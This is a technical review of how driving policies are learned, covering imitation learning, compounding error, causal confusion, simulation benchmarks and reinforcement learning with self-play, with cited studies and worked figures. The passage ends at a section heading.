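# Learning to drive among human drivers: imitation, reinforcement learning and self-play

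## The driving problem and the ways to learn it

Autonomous vehicles (AVs), which drive themselves, share public roads with human drivers. No rule book fully states those drivers' habits, so AVs must either learn them or learn to cope with them. For example, an AV may be waiting in a junction to turn left, with no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic, when another car approaches from the opposite direction. If the oncoming driver is about to slow down, the AV can turn safely and waiting only annoys the people behind, but if the driver is about to carry on, turning causes a crash.

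The traffic code gives an oncoming car priority over one turning left, but the turning driver still can't be sure what the oncoming driver will do. Oncoming drivers sometimes speed up to close the gap and sometimes slow down out of courtesy, as Lian, Zhang and colleagues note in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025), and people misjudge gaps and speeds. Drivers turning left also break the priority rule so often that an AV going straight must be ready to yield, according to *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022). An oncoming driver who flashes the headlights may be giving a warning rather than an offer to wait, and *DriveFoundry* (2026) advises judging the car's position and movement before turning.

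The oncoming driver must also guess what the turning driver will do, so Lian and colleagues treat the encounter as a game between two players. The turning driver can brake gently, hold speed or accelerate gently. The oncoming driver has the same options and two stronger ones. Each driver's payoff combines safety, time saved and obedience to traffic rules. It depends on both drivers' choices, so the turning driver's best action depends on what the oncoming driver does. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. It assumes that both drivers calculate perfectly and understand how the other decides. Lian and colleagues relax this assumption by modeling drivers who choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not every time.

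If each driver can only go or wait, the game has two stable outcomes. Either the oncoming car goes first or the turning car does, and both outcomes work if the drivers expect the same one. A convention, in this sense, is one of several workable ways to share the road, and it is safe only if other drivers follow it too. Conventions can be local. Pittsburgh, for example, has its own order of precedence for left turns, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) list in *Towards learning-based planning* among the peculiarities of the cities where they recorded traffic.

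### Seeing and deciding

A driving system has to work out what is around it and then decide how to move. The first task, perception, uses camera images and other sensor readings to identify lanes, lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The second is planning, and a controller then converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built a pipeline of this sort in *CARLA* (2017) and compared it with "end-to-end" networks, which go from images to driving commands in one step.

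The dispute over human data and self-play is mainly about planning. Many experiments remove perception from the problem by giving the planner the true positions of everything nearby. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) call such planners "privileged" and point out that a real perception system could supply the same inputs, though less accurately. Even perfect perception would not solve the left turn, because it would show where the oncoming car is but not what its driver intends.

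### How a policy learns

A policy is the learned function that maps what the car observes to its next action or planned path. For the left turn, it takes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and outputs an action such as "creep forward" or a path for the next few seconds.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. For example, if people waited for a gap of a certain size, the policy should too. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which treats driving as supervised prediction. Each training example pairs a situation, o, with the action, a, that the human took. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the sum of −log π(a | o) over all examples, so that it gives high probability to what the human did.

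Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, which scores what happens and need not specify how to drive. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple reward with no term for courtesy: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A policy that turns too early and crashes loses a point, and one that waits forever gains nothing, so training favours actions that get the car across intact. The trials take place in simulation because RL needs far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026).

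Pure RL is RL from scratch, with no human driving demonstrations in the training signal. For example, a policy might learn the left turn only by attempting it in simulation, including attempts that end in a crash. Pure RL still relies on other human input, since people write the reward and the simulator may take its maps, starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic.

Self-play is RL in which the policy being trained, or versions of it, also controls the other drivers. In Gigaflow, the simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), one network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian. It drives both the car turning left and the oncoming car, and it learns from both. But each copy has its own destination and driving style, which the others do not observe.

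The last distinction is between closed loop and open loop. In closed loop, the policy's actions change what it meets next, so if it edges into the junction, its next decision starts from there. In open loop, the recording continues regardless of what the policy does, and the test only compares the policy's intended path with the human's.

Scoring a policy by its average distance from a human driver's recorded position can rank unsafe driving above safe driving. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, gives the example of a human recorded at 100 km/h. A policy that keeps safely to the lane at 70 km/h is on average 18.75 metres from the human's position. A policy that keeps the human's speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, gets a better score because it is on average only 0.90 metres away.

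### Who drives the other cars

A closed-loop test needs other traffic, and much of what the test can show depends on how that traffic responds. Simulators use three kinds of traffic.

Log replay repeats recorded human paths, which do not react to the tested car. If the recording vehicle waited at the junction and the tested car turns instead, the oncoming car drives on as though the road were empty. Replay therefore greatly overstates how aggressive people are, as Montali, Lambert and colleagues explain in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). It can also produce collisions that no driver could prevent, such as when a replayed car hits the tested car from behind, so many tests separately count at-fault collisions, which are those the benchmark's rules attribute to the tested car.

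Rule-based traffic follows a fixed formula, usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which keeps a safe gap to the car ahead. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give it in this form, with the symbols lightly changed:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and d the desired gap. The exponent δ sets how sharply acceleration fades near the target speed. With δ at 4, a car at half its target speed accelerates at about 0.69a if the gap is twice the desired one and brakes at about 3a if it is half the desired one.

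An IDM car reacts only to what is in front of it. It ignores vehicles in the neighbouring lane even where the two lanes are about to merge, as Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues found in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). This explains why Montali and colleagues call IDM traffic overly accommodating, while *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes an IDM car at a junction that always forces its right of way. An IDM car makes no allowance for the tested car until that car is in its path, and then it always gives way. A human driver in the oncoming lane would be somewhere in between, and would start deciding earlier.

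In learned traffic, a model moves the other vehicles, usually after training on recordings of human driving. *nuPlan-R* replaces IDM cars with such a model, and its cars can yield at a junction, change lanes and cut in. These cars are only as realistic as their training allows. Montali and colleagues warn that prediction models trained in open loop recover poorly once a simulation drifts from familiar situations. They add that the recordings contain few of the near misses and distracted drivers that a safety test should include. In self-play, the policy itself drives the other vehicles, and the resulting traffic may not resemble human traffic at all.

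### The test beds

Five test beds supply most of the evidence on these questions. All five run in closed loop, though they test different things.

| Test bed | What one run consists of | Traffic | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, longest6 v2 | One of 36 routes of 1–2 km through synthetic towns | Rule-based, plus staged hazards | Jaeger and colleagues |
| nuPlan val14 | One of 1,118 recorded scenes, 15 seconds long | Log replay or IDM | Dauner and colleagues |
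| interPlan | One of 80 nuPlan scenes, altered to be harder | IDM, from cautious to assertive | Hallgarten and colleagues |
| Waymax | A recorded Waymo scene of about 9 seconds | Usually log replay or IDM | Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax* |
| WOSAC | 32 simulated versions of the next 8 seconds of a Waymo scene | The entrant's own models move everyone | Montali and colleagues |

CARLA is an open simulator with several benchmarks built on it. Its driving score, defined in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. An earlier version of the formula shrank this factor exponentially, so entrants could raise their scores by stopping partway, before they committed more infractions. CARLA has since made the penalty linear. Jaeger and colleagues adapted longest6 v2 from the older longest6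 benchmark. Traffic in the new version moves two to three times faster, so scores on the two are not comparable.

nuPlan starts from human driving recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and val14 is a standard selection of its scenes, covering 14 types. A planner receives one closed-loop score with replayed traffic ("non-reactive") and another with IDM vehicles ("reactive"), each from 0 to 100. Even in the reactive version, pedestrians and cyclists simply follow their recordings. The score is a weighted average of safe time gaps, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, which the benchmark then multiplies by penalties for serious failures. An at-fault collision with a vehicle usually brings the scene's score to zero. Running a red light costs nothing, according to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, whereas in CARLA it costs nearly as much as hitting a car. "Good driving"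 is partly a matter of which benchmark one asks.

Most val14 scenes require little more than following a lane. Hallgarten and colleagues made interPlan to correct this by adding construction sites, crashed and parked vehicles, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes. A car that stays stuck behind an obstacle scores zero, so a planner cannot pass just by being cautious. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a larger set of 335 scenes.

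Waymax runs scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Its IDM cars follow the recorded drivers' paths and adjust only their speed. Waymax reports collisions, departures from the road, progress along the route relative to the human driver, and other measures separately rather than combining them into one score. Any overlap between two vehicles counts as a collision, whoever caused it.

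The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) uses the same dataset to measure whether simulated road users behave like the recorded ones, rather than whether one car drives well. A collision count could not measure this, because simulated cars could avoid collisions by never moving. The original version takes nine measurements, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge, and calculates how probable the recorded values are given 32 simulated futures. The 2025 version adds traffic-light violations, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. A high score means human-like traffic, including some human faults. The practical maximum is below 1. In the 2023 version, a copy of the recorded future scores 0.722.

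### Three claims

Cornelisse and colleagues note that imitation has become the dominant approach to learned driving. Its defenders usually argue that human data is necessary because pure RL is impractical. They say that trial and error takes enormous amounts of experience and that no one can write down a reward that captures all of good driving. These objections are practical, so faster simulators or simpler rewards could overcome them.

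A second claim is that drivers who learn together learn to expect non-human partners. This would remain a concern even if pure RL turned out to be efficient. In self-play, for example, the oncoming car might learn to always brake for the turning car. Left turns would then go smoothly between copies of the policy, which all know this convention, but not when the oncoming driver was a person who didn't know it. *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. A good self-play score does not rule out this problem, because the partners in the test share the convention.

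Traffic made up only of AVs could be easier to drive in, since it would remove misjudged gaps and ambiguous headlight signals, but this depends largely on whether the AVs share a driving policy or can communicate. Lian and colleagues describe schemes in which vehicles negotiate with one another or a central manager directs them through the junction, but these assume a high share of connected AVs and well-developed communications. Two AVs from rival companies, with different policies and no link between them, would still have to work out which goes first.

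## Learning from records of human driving

Behaviour cloning trains on situations and actions that have to be extracted from recordings. A recording gives the position of every nearby road user several times a second, along with the map and the traffic lights. The observation for each moment is the information that would have been available to the policy, usually the last few seconds of movement.

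Public datasets often give vehicle positions rather than pedal and steering movements, so researchers have to infer the action from the vehicle's path. In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) used the change in position and heading, (Δx, Δy, Δθ), between two frames a tenth of a second apart as the action. They sorted these changes into 256 bins, which gave the policy a fixed list of actions to choose from.

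The policy π is a neural network that takes an observation o and gives each action a probability. Training minimises the loss −log π(a | o), called the negative log-likelihood of the human's action a. Suppose the human at the left turn waited. The loss is 0.11 if the policy gave waiting a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave waiting a probability of 0.01.

A short drive yields many examples. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) cut Waymo's recordings into 30-second segments and slid a window along each one in 1.5-second steps. Each window position gave one example, with 5 seconds of history and 11 seconds of future to predict, so 59.8 million segments became 541 million examples.

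Drivers do different things in the same situation. This is a problem if the policy predicts a single path and training penalises its distance from the human's, because predicting the average path then minimises the penalty. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) gives the example of a fork where some drivers go left and others right, so the average path runs between the lanes. A policy that outputs probabilities can keep both options and pick one when it drives.

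### Driving as a sequence of tokens

The modern form of behaviour cloning uses the same design as language models, which predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. A driving model has a vocabulary of short movements, called tokens, and predicts the next movement from the scene so far. SMART, a widely used open model, has 2,048 tokens, each describing half a second of travel (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024, *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*). The policy is then a classifier that chooses among these tokens, and the loss is the same negative log-likelihood as before.

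MotionLM, from Waymo, predicts tokens for several road users together, and Baniodeh and colleagues built on its design. Their model gives a future this probability:

p(A₁, A₂, …, A_T | S) = p(A₁ | S) × p(A₂ | A₁, S) × … × p(A_T | A₁, …, A_T₋₁, S)

S is the scene, including its recent history, and Aₜ is the set of tokens that all the modelled road users choose at step t. To produce a future, the model independently samples a token for each road user, moves them all, and repeats the process with the new positions as part of its input. If the turning car and the oncoming car both choose to go in the same step, neither can react to the other until the next step, about half a second later.

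During training, the model's input at every step is the recorded past, even where the model would have acted differently. Once it drives, its input depends on its own earlier actions. Most of the failures described below are related to this difference.

### Why cloning took hold

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces behaviour cloning to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a vehicle along a road by watching a human. NVIDIA's 2016 system did much the same with a far larger network and a front camera. ChauffeurNet, which Waymo researchers published in 2018, planned from a top-down drawing of the scene and trained partly on artificially disturbed examples, because plain cloning was not robust enough.

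The method's appeal is largely practical. A task is often easy to demonstrate but hard to write a reward for (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*), and training is often much more stable than in RL. The policy also learns from recorded drives, so its mistakes during training don't put anyone at risk.

Recordings are plentiful too, partly because a car with sensors records everyone around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the paths of other road users and tested how well the models predicted the recording car's path. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful for training as two to three miles of the recording car's own driving. But Waymo's vehicles recorded all of the data, so the observed drivers were always near a Waymo car, and footage from elsewhere might transfer less well.

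A policy cloned from human driving can learn conventions without anyone having to notice them or write them down. If drivers in a city routinely let the first left-turning car go ahead of oncoming traffic, the recordings contain that habit. The policy picks up bad habits in the same way, so the choice of drivers matters. For examples of the recording car's own driving, Baniodeh and colleagues used only trips with a trained safety driver at the wheel.

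### What more data buys

Baniodeh and colleagues also measured how cloning improves with scale. Their dataset held 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on seven budgets of computation. For each budget C, they looked for the number of parameters N and the number of training examples D that gave the lowest loss:

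N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The exponents behind these two figures are uncertain by 0.08 and 0.06, respectively. At a given budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which helps because a car has to run it quickly on board. It also needs far more data for its size, and the researchers suspect this is because uncommon manoeuvres take many examples to learn.

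A lower prediction loss does not guarantee better driving, so they also tested the models in closed loop. After brief extra training to follow a route, each model drove through 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, while cloned models that could react controlled the rest. Failures fell steadily as training compute increased.

Earlier comparisons, including the one by Dauner and colleagues, found that open-loop accuracy was a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Both findings can be right, because those studies compared planners of different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues varied only the scale of one design. Their definition of failure also favours imitation, since a scene counted as failed if the model caused a collision or, even when driving safely, made much more or much less progress than the human had. They add that their budgets cover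 too narrow a range to establish a power law for closed-loop failures.

In another study of scaling, Cornelisse and colleagues trained SMART on increasing amounts of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it among replayed human traffic, reporting the best variant for each amount of data.

| Human driving used to train SMART | At-fault collisions (%) | Off-road (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25.0 | 18.6 |
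| 30 minutes | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| 3 hours | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| 30 hours | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 52 days | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The first few hours of data help a great deal, but later gains require much more. Halving the at-fault collisions took about 40 times as much data, from 30 hours to 52 days. When SMART drove every road user in the scene rather than one car, its off-road rate stayed between 53% and 56% however much data it was trained on.

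### Small errors that grow

A cloned policy is trained on situations that human drivers encountered, but when it drives, its own actions lead it into different ones. If it drifts towards the kerb, its view of the road is one that rarely appears in recordings of careful driving, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and the drift grows. This is called compounding error, and the mismatch between the situations in training and those the policy encounters is called covariate shift or distribution shift.

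Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard bound. Let ε be the policy's average chance of choosing a wrong action in the situations that the human met. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Then:

cost of the cloned policy ≤ cost of the human + εT²

A nine-second Waymo scene at ten steps a second has T = 90. If ε is 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 0.001 × 90² = 8.1, which is like driving wrongly for 8.1 of the 90 steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be 0.001 × 90 = 0.09.

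The bound contains T² because one mistake can spoil every step after it. The chance of a first mistake during a drive is about εT, and that mistake can lead to errors on up to T steps. Ross and colleagues point out that the total error does grow with T² in some problems. But this is the worst case, and a car that drifts five centimetres may well drift back.

They also give a bound for a policy whose training covers the situations it gets itself into. Its extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human drives from then on. If the human could correct the mistake at once, u would be about 1 and the bound would be the 0.09 above. That is realistic for a small drift within the lane, but not for a turn across the path of an oncoming car, after which no one may be able to recover. There, u can approach T, and the advantage over the earlier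 bound disappears. The meaning of ε also differs between the two bounds. In this one, it is the error rate in the situations the policy gets itself into, where 0.001 may be harder to achieve.

### Is the square necessary?

Foster and colleagues later narrowed the gap by showing that cloning's cost can grow only in proportion to T if it trains with the log-likelihood loss. Adding up the log-probabilities of every action in a drive gives the log-probability of the whole drive, so this loss fits the policy to entire drives. With n recorded drives, the policy's chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a drive is at most of the order of log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies that the network could represent. This bound does not depend on the length of the drive. A departure can add at most T to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most of the order of T × log|Π|/n.

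Foster and colleagues tested this prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They lengthened the tasks, rescaled the rewards to keep scores comparable, and found that cloned policies fell no further behind the expert on longer tasks. The figure of 8.1 is still a worst case for a given error rate, but the same recordings can support a better guarantee than the older analysis implied.

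Human driving doesn't fully meet the conditions for this result. The expert has to do the same thing every time in the same situation, and people don't. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues found that growth with T² can return unless mistakes are recoverable. The network also has to be able to represent the expert, and it can't represent a driver who reacts to something the sensors missed. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the network can't represent the expert, the errors of next-token prediction again grow with the length of the sequence.

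How fast the error grows also depends on the type of action. If steering and acceleration are continuous quantities, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). With discrete tokens, it grows at most polynomially. The proof for continuous actions uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the recordings. No smooth, deterministic policy can both copy the expert closely and keep both systems steady, so small errors grow in one of them.

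The same work found that, for continuous actions, recordings that cover enough variation around the expert's usual path remove the problem of compounding error. Policies that sample from several possible actions can reduce it, as can policies that commit to a few actions at a time, a practice called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that, in smooth and predictable systems, a policy that acts on an older observation gets the same reduction in compounding error as one that commits to several actions. The drawback in traffic is that a car that acts on old information reacts late.

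### Teaching a policy to recover

If the trouble is that recordings show too few recoveries, one answer is to collect more of them. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, does this in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
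4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. The policy steered from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps from the human player, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15.

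The loop is hard to run on real roads because a half-trained policy has to drive into bad situations and a human has to label each one. Zhang and colleagues consider this infeasible at scale, and de Haan and colleagues add that it may be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a learner reaches.

Training on perturbed data avoids the need for an expert. ChauffeurNet shifted the recorded car away from its true path and drew a new path that brought it back, so the policy saw examples of recovery that no one had driven. SMART and a similar model, Trajeglish, instead add noise to the recorded tokens. This noise has brought little or no improvement on the WOSAC realism benchmark. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the noise isn't based on the policy's own mistakes, so it produces many errors that the policy would never make and few of those that it would.

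Their own method, CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K), lets the policy make its own errors but keeps it near the recording. It starts from a model already trained by ordinary cloning. At each step, it takes the K tokens with the highest probability under the policy and executes the one that ends closest to where the human went. The next step starts from that position. The training target at each step is the token from the whole vocabulary that would best bring the car back to the human's path. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood, and the method needs no reward or expert.

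The left turn shows why the policy should not choose freely during this training. If the human turned left and the policy reasonably goes straight on, the recorded path is no longer a useful target, because returning to it would mean cutting across the junction. CAT-K picks a left-turning token if K is large enough to include one, which keeps the recording useful as a target. When K covers the whole vocabulary, the method becomes ordinary cloning, and when K is 1, the policy drives by its own first choice.

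Zhang and colleagues compared these options by fine-tuning the same SMART model in several ways and testing it on 880 WOSAC scenes. The cloned model scored 0.758 for realism. CAT-K with K = 32 raised the score to 0.762, while sampling from the policy's five most likely tokens, regardless of how close they were to the recording, lowered it to 0.648. On the public leaderboard, a 7-million-parameter model with CAT-K scored 0.7702, beating a 102-million-parameter model from the same family, which scored 0.7614. Some of that lead came from other improvements, since the small model reached 0.7671 with careful tuning and no CAT-K.

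The effect was larger when the model drove one car rather than simulating all the traffic. CAT-K cut the collision rate by 25.7%, from 5.68% to 4.22%, and the off-road rate by 33.9%, from 0.53% to 0.35%. The test had only 880 scenes, so the off-road figures are based on very few events. The collision figures are more reliable, but a rate of 4.22% still leaves much to fix.

### Copying the last action

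Giving a cloned policy more information can make it drive worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The human brakes at every step until the light turns green and then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the light changes, so it scores very well on recordings, but on the road it would never move off.

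In the copycat problem, a cloned policy learns to repeat its previous action. The problem arises when actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs, for example by comparing two camera frames. To look for it, Wen and colleagues cloned policies for six simulated robots, giving each policy two successive observations. They then trained a separate network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policies were more predictable than the experts. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about eight times smaller for the cloned policy than for the expert. The policies that repeated themselves most tended to earn the least reward.

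In driving, the shortcut is often to rely on the car's own speed. Most recordings show steady driving, so the current speed predicts the speed over the next few seconds well. KE:SAI describes the resulting policy as one that holds its speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

The copycat problem is a form of what de Haan and colleagues named causal confusion, in which the policy mistakes something that accompanies the human's action for its cause. They illustrate it with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on. This rule fits the recordings but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the policy brakes.

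Their experiments recreated this situation in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input, in some games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving test by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's past path predicted human driving better than one without it, but averaged 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38 for the other, though the results varied widely between runs.

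Researchers have tried several ways to remove the shortcut. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal signals, and trained the policy to prevent this. They also gave the second network the correct next action, so that the training did not push the policy to discard information it needed for driving. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset either by running the network and measuring its reward or by asking an expert a few questions. They needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger.

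KE:SAI addresses this problem by initially withholding inputs that a policy can use as shortcuts. The network first learns only to recognise what is in the camera image. It then learns to drive with access to the car's speed, and in the last stage it receives target points along the route. Target points are another shortcut, because a policy can steer straight at them even when they lie off the road. KE:SAI therefore hides each of the three points 91% of the time, so about 75% of examples in this stage contain none. The training uses about 1,800 hours of public data, a small fraction of Waymo's.

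*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix or a resource-intensive method such as DAgger, and that no one has shown that a fix for one form works on another. It also reports a dispute over whether causal confusion is a separate fault or another result of covariate shift. The answer matters little to a designer, because accuracy on recorded driving doesn't reveal the fault in either case.

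### What the human saw and the sensors did not

Some failures would remain even if the policy copied the human perfectly. Grislain and colleagues describe a car that must drive in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The human drove fast because the road ahead was visible. The car should slow down in fog, but the recordings contain no example of this. This mismatch between what the demonstrator and the learner can observe is called the imitation gap. It can also arise on a clear day, for example if a driver brakes at the sound of a horn and the car has no microphone.

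They first demonstrated the gap in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The expert always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the learner could see only a small area around itself. The learner needed to explore, but the expert never did, so cloning could not teach exploration. When the expert had the same restricted view as the learner, cloning worked well.

The IGDrivSim benchmark applies the same idea to driving in the Waymax simulator. It limits the policy's information, for example by hiding everything more than four metres away, adding errors of several metres to the car's position, or hiding other vehicles at random 70% of the time. To compensate, it combines behavioural cloning with RL that penalises collisions and leaving the road. With a four-metre view, adding the penalty reduced the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 7.2% to 4.3%, but collisions barely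 changed, at about 24% of scenes.

The maze is better evidence for the imitation gap than the driving test. Restricting the view to four metres raised the cloned policy's collision rate only from 22.2% to 24.3%, so the restricted view explains few of its collisions. The penalty also helped when the policy had the full view. Grislain and colleagues argue that even the full view differs from what a human perceives. But the penalty applied while the policy was driving in simulation, whereas cloning used only the recorded path. The improvement could therefore come from practice in situations that the policy's own driving led to, which would reduce compounding error even without an imitation gap.

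DAgger does not generally solve this problem, because an expert who can see through the fog will keep recommending the speed that suits a clear road. Grislain and colleagues note that methods of this kind can work if the learner can succeed by doing what the expert does, but in fog the learner has to drive differently.

### Dangerous moments are rare

Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get out of it. Baniodeh and colleagues filtered their data for interesting and varied scenes, but still describe it as dominated by behavior such as driving straight. Waymo chose the scenes in its public dataset for their interactions between road users, but when Grislain and colleagues kept only scenes in which the recording car's path crossed another road user's, they discarded about half of the 487,002 training scenes.

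The loss function makes this worse because it counts every example equally. In a dataset of 100,000 ordinary examples and one emergency, raising the probability of the correct emergency action from 0.01 to 0.9 would lower the total loss by 4.5. Raising the probability of the correct action in the ordinary examples from 0.9 to 0.90005 would lower it by 5.6. An improvement in routine driving too small for any passenger to notice would therefore reduce the loss more than learning to handle the emergency.

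*Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) reports this failure in practice. A cloned policy did not avoid obstacles well enough when it drove on different days in the place where its training data was collected. The data contained fewer examples of avoiding obstacles than of driving through open space. Codevilla (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, likewise found that dataset bias limited cloned policies, although these policies scored best on the benchmarks of the time and handled complex manoeuvres that no one had programmed.

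Engineers can partly correct the balance between common and rare scenes by choosing what the policy trains on. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a study in which Zheng and colleagues sorted 30,000 hours of driving into 23 types of scene and achieved significant gains by increasing the share of rare scenes. This works only for scenes that someone has already recorded. Perturbed data can add examples of recovering from a bad position in the lane, but it cannot show how other drivers would have responded, because they never saw the car there.

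## What reinforcement learning needs before it can drive

A policy trained by RL can practise near misses that nobody recorded, because its own mistakes lead it into them. But RL needs far more driving than anyone does in a lifetime, a reward that separates good driving from bad, and other road users to practise with. Recordings of human traffic supply only part of this.

### Experience and the rarity of crashes

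RL makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. If the reward is +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, the policy has to crash to learn to avoid crashes. At first it crashes too often to practise on public roads, and once it drives well, it crashes too rarely to learn much more from crashes.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. For a car that averages 30 km/h and makes ten decisions a second, this works out as:

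800,000 km ÷ 30 km/h ≈ 26,700 hours ≈ 96 million seconds

96 million seconds × 10 decisions per second = 960 million decisions per crash

One car driving day and night would take three years to have one such crash, and one crash is not enough to tell whether a new version of a policy is safer than the previous one. The same researchers cite one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco, or about 30 million decisions, though the two figures may not count the same kinds of crash. Near misses are more common, but a policy learns from them only if they affect its reward, and they don't affect the simple reward above.

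### Lane following on a real car

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the British company Wayve nonetheless used RL to train a real car from scratch in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a title that KE:SAI later reused. Their car was a Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy began with random parameters and used one camera's image, the car's speed and its steering angle to choose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the total reward amounted to the distance driven before someone had to intervene.

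The algorithm trained two networks. An "actor" chose the action, and a "critic" estimated how much reward would follow from it. Training adjusted the critic to satisfy this relation:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for action a in situation s, r is the reward received at the next step, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Training then shifted the actor towards actions with higher estimates. The algorithm added random noise to the steering and speed to discover better actions, and the team had to balance this noise against the safety driver's comfort.

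A car that drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions over the 250 metres. After 35 training episodes, which covered 299 metres and took 37 minutes, the learned policy needed one. A version that first compressed the camera image needed none after 11 episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 196 metres, less than the length of the road. These are the best results for each version, and the team had tuned the algorithm in a simulator beforehand.

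The car learned quickly partly because the task was narrow. It earned reward whenever it moved forward, and a steering mistake soon ended the episode. The task included no destination or junctions. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team cancelled the episode and restored the network to its earlier state, so the policy learned nothing from meeting them. Kendall and colleagues point out that their reward might teach a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain, and that the training signal weakens as the car improves and interventions become rare. A policy that crashed as rarely as people do would get very little signal.

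### Writing down what good driving is

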